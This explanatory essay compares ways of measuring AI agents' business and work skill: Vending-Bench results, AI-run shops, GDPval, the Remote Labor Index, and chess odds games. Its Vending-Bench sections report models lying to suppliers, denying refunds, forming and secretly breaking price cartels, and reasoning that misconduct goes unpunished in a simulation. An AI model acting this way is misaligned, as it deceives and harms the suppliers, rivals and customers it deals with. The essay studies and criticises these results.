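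Inc. reported the first two averages when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported the third, which was a record when Andon Labs published it that summer. Newer models have not always earned more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. In June, Fable 5 finished well below Opus 4.7, which then held the record.

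Agents still have a lot of room to improve on this test. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, although this figure doesn't come from a person playing. Opus 5's record is about 18% of that estimate. METR's task suite, by contrast, has little room left to measure improvement in the strongest agents.

Five runs are too few to measure precisely a result that depends on so many events. Suppose a model's final balance typically varies by $2,000 from one run to the next. The standard error is then about $900 for a model's five-run average and about $1,260 for the difference between two models' averages, so a gap of less than about $2,500 could easily be due to chance. Under that assumption, Opus 5 is clearly ahead of Opus 4.6, by about $3,200, but a lead half that size would not show which model was better. Doing 20 runs per model would halve the standard errors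 but cost four times as much.

### Weaknesses that multiply

The balance depends on several skills at once. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and that it kept its machine stocked while Opus 4.8's was often mostly empty. If two agents both sell drinks at $2, one that pays 50 cents a bottle and sells 100 a week makes a profit of $150, while one that pays $1 and sells only 50 because its machine is half empty makes $50. The second agent might get half marks on separate test questions about bargaining and restocking, but it earns a third of the first agent's profit.

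A single mistake can also lose more money than a model would earn in a year. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6's average balance after a year. One of Andon Labs' founders, quoted in Backlist, said that Anthropic's own report on Opus 4.8 explains the poor result, because it describes the model as less robust against agents that try to exploit it.

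Andon Labs had to read what the agent did to learn this, because the final balance alone would not have shown it. Among other things, the agent rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 earned more when set to reason less. At its maximum setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the next setting down, so its working memory filled up more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget more. Opus 4.8 still earned less than Opus 4.7 at the better setting, but testing only the maximum setting would have exaggerated the gap. Fable 5's results were similar at every setting.

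### Several agents, the same customers

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines in one location, where they compete for the same customers, who nearly always pick the cheapest option. The agents can also message each other, trade goods and agree on prices. The main results from spring and summer 2026 follow.

| Month | Agents compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 earned more |
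| May | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 lost to both |
| June | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 lost to both |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | About $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 |

The April result drew attention because of how GPT-5.5 won. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an interest in the comparison. His description of GPT-5.5's tactics as "clean" was also somewhat overstated, since the model took part in price cartels (agreements between competitors to keep prices up).

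By June, GPT-5.5 was turning down offers to join cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs, Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its messages were also about coordination.

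The July runs show how much an agent can gain by deceiving a rival. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one episode, in which all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. If 90 customers a day split evenly among the three machines at $2.15, each agent would sell 30 bottles and make $19.50. At $2.14, Sol could sell all 90 and make $57.60 a day until the others noticed.

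Across all runs, Andon Labs counted 11 broken truces by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 once dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents Opus 5's $11,182 as the result of this competition. TechFeed attributes it to the single-player test, which fits much better with an Arena balance of about $7,000. Opus 5 set the record in the single-player test but came second to Sol in the Arena, by about $400 over six runs. That gap is too small to show that Sol is the better competitor.

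A model's Arena balance also depends on its competitors. A cartel raises everyone's income and a price war lowers it, so a model that earns $7,000 against one group of rivals may have played better than one that earns $8,000 against another. Whether a model's decisions look shrewd or naive can also depend on whether its rivals keep their promises.

### Profit from lies and cartels

Claude Opus 4.6 earned its $8,017 partly by lying. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered over 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had been buying elsewhere. According to Claude World, this got it a 40% price cut. It also left refunds unpaid, and its review of the year listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

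Evaluators have good reason to count such profits as capability. The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year, and a lie that lowers the price of stock helps it do so. Some of the lies also take skill. In an early Arena run, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a cartel, and Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, then denied this months later in simulated time. To make such a plan work, an agent has to understand what its competitors want and remember what it has told them. An evaluator who wants to know how much damage an agent could do would have to count these abilities.

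On the other hand, many of the gains require no skill. Any model can ignore an email about a refund, and a model that refuses to collude may know how to do it. Andon Labs quotes reasoning in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered collusion and decided that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Some of the difference between its balance and a less scrupulous model's would then be due to propensity rather than skill.

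The size of that difference is hard to judge from these results. Across six Arena runs in July, Sol paid $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, and it still won. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and earned less, but most of the failures Andon Labs lists are ordinary business mistakes, such as overpaying and running out of stock. Fable 5 went back to lying and still lost. These results don't prove that lying is unprofitable, since the models differ in many other ways.

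A fairer test would run each model twice, once with permission to use any tactic and once with a clear ban on lying and price-fixing. Suppose model A makes $9,000 with permission and $6,000 under the ban, while model B makes $7,000 both times. A is then better at making money by any means, but B is better at making it honestly. These are different goals, so most of the dispute disappears once the goal specifies which tactics are allowed. The test only works if models obey the ban. TechRepublic mentions a separate benchmark of AI managers in which an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

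Dishonesty also carries fewer penalties in the simulation than it would in a real market. Agents could report misconduct to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. In one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. Elsewhere it noted that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors anyway. A real shopkeeper who did this would risk fines and the loss of suppliers and customers. Some of what looks like business skill may therefore be due to the lack of legal enforcement.

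Models often recognise that they are in a simulation, which makes their restraint and their misconduct equally hard to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model avoids easily detected misconduct more than harmful misconduct. Days before the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. That finding and the July results can both be right, because they come from different tests. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

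### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has put agents in charge of real shops as well, starting with the office shop it ran with Anthropic, Project Vend.

| Shop | What it sold | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, first phase | Snacks, custom merchandise, engraved tungsten cubes | A loss |
| Anthropic's offices, second phase | Similar goods, in three cities | Few weeks of loss |
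| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Vending machine goods | Bankruptcy |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Candles, books, games, food | About $13,000 down in an early report |
| Café in Stockholm | Café food and drink | 44,000 kronor in sales |

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that in the first phase at Anthropic, staff goaded the agent into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Futurism adds that the agent had also bought a PlayStation, some wine and a live fish.

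Simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 try to cheat the agent, but simulated customers mostly buy or ask for refunds. Real customers with spare time kept trying new arguments until one worked. Giving in to such customers may be a more serious weakness for a public-facing shop than paying too much for stock, and the agent's balance in the simulation is a poor guide to it.

Andon Market's agent, Luna, initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to manage a building and employees as well as stock. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and got an employee to come in at the last minute. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on the *New York Times*, reports that later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered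 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, but they ended up on sale in the shop. The goods had no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna for prices by telephone. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) mentions that Luna tried to recruit someone in Afghanistan and claimed in calls to have ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell.

Vending-Bench 2 could not have exposed most of these failures, because running a vending machine doesn't involve rotas or job interviews. It can expose bad stock choices like Luna's repeated candle orders, since an agent that buys the wrong stock in the simulation also ends up with less money. The real shops and the simulation have mostly used different models, so nobody can calculate how much a model's performance drops when it moves from the simulation to a real shop.

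The store's losses depend on much more than Luna. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article citing Bloomberg, reports the loss of about $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop must earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day, and one shop assistant at $22 to $24 an hour costs about $180 for eight hours. If Luna meant $500 in sales, that leaves only about $70 a day to pay for the goods. Slashdot's September item reports on a visit by the news site SFGATE, under a headline saying that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. A human manager might also have failed at that location, and Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with a human manager for comparison.

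High sales don't show that an agent made a profit, because it can sell a lot by charging less than it paid. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the apparently successful first two weeks of a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona. The 44,000 kronor that Distill Intelligence reports is sales, not profit, and Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity. The same caution applies to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which records over $14,000 in total sales from seven vending machines in company offices.

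People also help these agents in ways that the financial accounts don't show. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and helped with permits, which Luna struggled with. It formally employs the staff, guarantees their wages, and says it will step in when needed. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. These protections are sensible for the employees, but they mean that the shop's results depend on human help as well as on the agent. The accounts for the office vending machines reflect such help better, because Andon Labs may charge the agent a fee for helping with orders or restocking. An evaluator could do the same in a shop by logging every intervention and charging the agent for the time.

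### GDPval and the judgment of experts

A business takes months to produce one result. Evaluators can collect many more results by giving agents separate paid tasks, but this leaves out most of what happens between tasks.

OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. The occupations include compliance officer, estate agent and film editor. A professional and an AI model each produce a deliverable for the same task, and an expert in the field compares the two deliverables without knowing which is the model's. A model's score is the share of tasks on which its work wins or ties.

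GPT-4o scored 13.7% in the first results, from 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In updated results, several models passed 50% and the best reached about 74%. OpenAI treats 50% as parity with experts.

Because ties count in full, 50% is a generous definition of parity. A model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45% would score 55%, although the experts preferred the human's work more often. The model that scored 74% lost about 26% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless 48% or more were ties.

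Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI has made public to compare models. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the models get a web browser and a command line, and blind comparisons between pairs of deliverables produce an Elo rating. On the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. The Elo formula gives Opus 5.5 an expected score of just over 51% against either of them, and 82% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating the company fixes at 1600. The comparisons don't include human work, so the ratings can't show whether a model has surpassed the experts.

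These tests can also give a model a lower score for stopping early. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of this leaderboard. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Astra may have been less able to do the work or quicker to declare it finished.

### Whole freelance projects

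The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. The organisers gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, worth about $144,000 in total (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work, such as a 3D model of a ring, a floor plan or an animated advertisement.

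People then compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, they reported that the agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

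The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these later results. Each project count is the whole number out of 240 that matches the rate.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Chance could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lead is harder to explain by chance, but it had a budget of $150 per project, while the models below it had $50. The organisers gave it more because its tokens cost more and they wanted most projects to finish before the money ran out.

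Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. The three newest models also worked in stronger harnesses. Each had a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improves results, since agents tend to overrate their own work. The older models have not been run in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the set-up.

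Human judging is slow and expensive, so the organisers also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than double the rates from human judges, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One project suggests how the AI judge went wrong. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still poor at operating that kind of software.

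### Why 74% and 16% can both be right

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare an AI system's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so their scoring rules explain less of the gap between their results than one might expect.

The work in the two tests differs much more. GDPval mainly requires documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets, which models can produce largely by writing text or code. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video, audio, architecture and 3D design, where an agent has to use graphical software and check how the result looks or sounds. Agents do no worse on those of its projects that took professionals longer, so a time horizon describes these results badly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

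GDPval is therefore more relevant to a company that wants reports drafted, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to a design studio. At Fable 5's rate, a studio that gave every commission to the agent would get about one acceptable result in six, and would have to pay someone to identify the acceptable ones.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the kind of test. Fable 5 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, yet it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the June Arena runs. Unlike in the Arena, success on a freelance project such as designing a ring doesn't depend on whether a competitor keeps a promise, and the task doesn't change after the agent has spent its money.

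Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, and OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval doesn't cover interactive work. In both tests, someone has already found the client, agreed on what the client wants and collected the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

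## Separating skill from resources

Claude Fable 5 completed more projects than any rival on the Remote Labor Index, but it also had three times the budget of the models below it. Most agents' scores similarly reflect both skill and resources. An evaluator can separate the two by giving the systems the same resources, or by varying the resources to see how much the results change. Chess players have an older method, the odds game, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap.

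### Conditions to report

To compare two systems' scores, we need to know what resources each system had. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is a useful example because it specifies nearly all of them. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The table gives the conditions for GPT-6 Astra's official run, as described by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

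| Condition | GPT-6 Astra's official run |
|---|---|
| Model | A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness | A published agent program with memory and a to-do list |
| Tools | Command line, text editor, Lean, algebra software |
| Computing budget | $300 per conjecture |
| Other money | None |
| Time | 72 hours of working time per conjecture |
| Information | 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, no internet |
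| Copies | One agent, which could delegate work to helpers |
| Attempts | One per conjecture |

For an agent that runs a shop, the "other money" row would list its starting balance, which affects its profit. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, should be listed beside the model's name. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the organisation had time to run Opus 5 at only one effort setting on one of its tests.

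Conditions can differ a lot even between two tests from the same organisation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of unsolved problems, on which each model gets four runs per problem, a web search tool and up to one million output tokens per run. If a model solved more problems there than on the Erdős set, the reason could be the different conditions as well as easier problems.

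### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores in September 2026 were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

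The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
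|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Extra spending can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. A model that retains its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again on every turn.

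TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a 55-point improvement, but the other 37 points of the published 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what performance a customer could expect when using OpenAI's own features. But even a shared interface can favour one company. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude.

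### Two conjectures or five

In its official run on the Erdős set, Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
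|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. The larger budget probably explains much of the difference between two and five problems solved, but the changes to the set-up and the repeated attempts may also have contributed.

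The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Counting only the cheapest success on each problem gives a total of $1,586 for all five, because nearly all the money went on failures. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that published solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", because announcements of AI mathematics usually leave out the failures.

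People and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. To compare that release with Astra's two solutions, a reader would need to know how many attempts OpenAI made, what they cost and how much mathematicians helped.

Repeated attempts can make an agent with a modest success rate look highly skilled. An agent with a one-in-three chance of success on each independent attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 98% chance in ten. Retrying is a real advantage in Lean, where software can identify a correct proof, but a negotiator who insults a supplier may not get another attempt.

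### Success at each budget

A score at a fixed budget is one point on the curve of an agent's success rate against its cost. An evaluator who tests two agents at several budgets can plot both curves and see whether the agents' ranking changes with the budget.

| Cost per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 55% | 80% |

The curves cross at $10, so neither agent is more capable at every budget. The better choice depends on what a success is worth. If a success is worth $20, agent A with a $1 budget is the best option, earning 0.4 × $20 − $1 = $7 per task on average. If it is worth $1,000, agent B with a $100 budget earns $700 per task on average, while A earns at most $490, with a $10 budget.

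If one agent's curve is higher throughout, that agent is better at every budget tested, but it may not be better at larger budgets. An evaluator who had stopped at $5 would have had no reason to prefer agent B.

Published results rarely include whole curves. Many leaderboards instead mark a frontier, the set of agents that no rival beats on both cost and accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a typical benchmark, and the most expensive model was on it for only one of nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

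The gain in accuracy from one agent to the next on the cost-accuracy frontier is often too small to distinguish from noise. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, examined 35 such steps across seven benchmarks and could not establish in 27 of them that the more expensive agent was more accurate. Reported costs also differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. Two cost-accuracy curves may therefore appear to cross only because of noise or inconsistent accounting.

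The choice of cost unit also matters. Dollar costs are useful to buyers, but a price cut changes an agent's results on this measure even if the agent stays the same. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* measured cost in tokens, but for only one when it measured cost in dollars. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower cost per correct answer. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on tasks for general assistants, a Claude Sonnet model had cheaper tokens than an Opus model but cost $0.44 per correct answer, against $0.24 for Opus, because Sonnet used more tokens and made more mistakes.

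Counting steps measures resource use without relying on prices, but *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, cautions that harnesses count steps differently. With that caveat, it reports that Kimi K3 reached top accuracy in one harness in about half the steps a simpler harness needed for similar scores.

### What a low score leaves open

*Elicitation* means getting the best performance out of a system through better prompts, tools, settings or training. A system's score depends on both what it can do and how well the evaluators did this.

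GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, but Astra's later results with ARC Prize's own Provider Adapter support this explanation.

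A success is therefore clearer evidence about ability than a failure. If an agent genuinely solves a task, it can do so with those resources at least some of the time. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may not have tried, or nobody may have found the right set-up. The Erdős scores could also understate mathematical ability because a model may find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean for $300. When an OpenAI model resolved one famous Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

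A different set-up would not raise every low score by much. In 21 of 36 comparisons in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy. Adamczewski and Bloom note that neither their helper agents nor their library of papers had improved accuracy on an earlier set of conjectures. A sensible evaluator keeps trying new set-ups until scores stop improving, and spends the same effort on each system. Companies rarely do this for a rival's model, so their comparisons deserve some suspicion even when every number is correct.

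### An amateur against Stockfish

In odds games, the players deliberately make their resources unequal to find the handicap that cancels the difference in skill.

One amateur, with a strength of about 1100 on FIDE's scale, tried this against Stockfish 14. The Elo formula would give the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million from the normal starting position.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | Amateur's results |
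|---|---|
| Knight | Lost every game |
| Rook | About 20 losses, then a draw, then a first win some 30 games later |
| Two bishops | Two wins in four games |
| Queen | Nine wins in ten games |

The amateur tried to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights leaves 27 points against 18, which raises the advantage to 50%. Fewer pieces also leave the engine with fewer ways to set traps.

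A resource is worth little if its holder can't use it in time. For example, a rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but it was much less help against Stockfish. The rook starts in a corner, where it does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference in material.

The amateur concluded that there is always some imbalance in resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, but conceded that the experiment shows very little about how large it would have to be outside chess. A critic objected that Stockfish's developers had not trained it for such positions. In normal play it would never lose its queen in the first few moves, so the engine faced unfamiliar positions while the human could play ordinary chess. On this view, the experiment measured the handicap needed to beat Stockfish, and beating a different engine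 might take a much larger one.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) provides good evidence for the objection. An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. A deep search reveals how perfect play would defeat each trap, so the engine stops setting traps, even against people who would fall for them. Joshi's method searches the opponent's replies briefly and then freezes the engine's estimate of how likely each one is. The simulated opponent keeps making a weaker player's mistakes while the engine goes on improving its own moves. The table compares the two methods for an engine playing without its queen against a fixed opponent.

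| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Results with the ordinary method improved when the number of positions rose from 100 to 800 but got worse when it rose to 20,000, while results with Joshi's method kept improving.

### Engines trained to play at odds

Special versions of Leela Chess Zero, the engine that competes in TCEC, play odds games on the chess site Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the most careful test against people. Nineteen strong players met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and prize money gave them a reason to play seriously. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed on up to 12 boards at once, using a graphics card in a home computer.

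Leela played 31 of the games without a rook. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. Twelve of the 17 players who faced this handicap were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength, so the report puts the rating for an even match higher, at 2400. By Stockfish's measure, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90%.

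The next table gives estimates of the FIDE rating a person needs for an even result against Leela. The queen figures come from a post in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The figure for queen against knight, in which Leela gives up its queen and its opponent gives up a knight, comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Human's thinking time | Rating for an even result |
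|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2000 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |
| Queen against knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | about 2580 |
| Queen | 5 minutes, or 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2350 |
| Queen | 1 minute + 1 second a move | about 2550 |

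Some of these figures are little more than informed guesses. The Jerusalem event had only five games at two-knight odds and two at knight odds. In a survey of games in the same forum thread, the even rating for queen odds in blitz is 2767 on Lichess's scale when Leela has White, which is probably closer to 2500 than to 2350 on FIDE's scale. The figure is 160 points lower when Leela has Black and so moves second.

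Thinking time matters more than the choice between a knight and a rook. A player rated about 2400 can hold the chess engine Leela level at rook odds (Leela starts the game without a rook) with 90 minutes, but needs a rating of around 2900 with three minutes, which is higher than the classical rating of any player in history. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He had earlier lost at knight odds by 14 to 2 and drawn a faster match at queen odds.

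Practice is another resource. In the queen-against-knight challenge, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished with a winning score. He won 20–14 after a losing first day, and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped.

Weaker players can beat Leela too if the handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games, beat Leela in about 40 minutes of play when it started without its bishops and knights. The post's Lichess statistics probably make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many others copy Leela's fast play or resign early.

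An extra piece is worth less to weaker players, because they are likely to lose it again. One grandmaster estimates that an extra knight offsets a gap of about 1,000 rating points when the player receiving it is near international master level, about 600 for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. So even within chess, material does not make up for skill at a fixed rate.

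The rate also changes as engines improve. In the mid-2010s, the best engine was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz at knight odds. By 2026, Leela could beat most of them after giving up its queen for a knight. The amateur was right that a large enough handicap defeats any engine, but people have repeatedly underestimated how large it has to be.

### How far the analogy goes

A chess player can gain a stronger piece during a game only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board. But a business agent that makes a profit can buy stock, rent computing power or run more copies of itself, so a small early lead in skill can remove a handicap in resources. The richer side can reinvest too, and if its money grows faster than its rival learns, the handicap grows. It is hard to predict which will happen from the starting position alone.

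Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves, whereas in Vending-Bench Arena Claude Opus 5 set itself up as a wholesaler, an option nobody had suggested. A skilled agent has more to gain where there are many such options. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, anyone who has learned the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player, and further skill doesn't help.

Many real plans depend on events that nobody can predict well, such as next year's weather, and on information that thinking alone can't supply. A more skilled agent should still do better on average over many such plans, but it could easily lose a single contest. I am therefore only partly convinced by the argument some people make that intelligence must count for far more in the real world than in chess because the world offers so many more possible moves.

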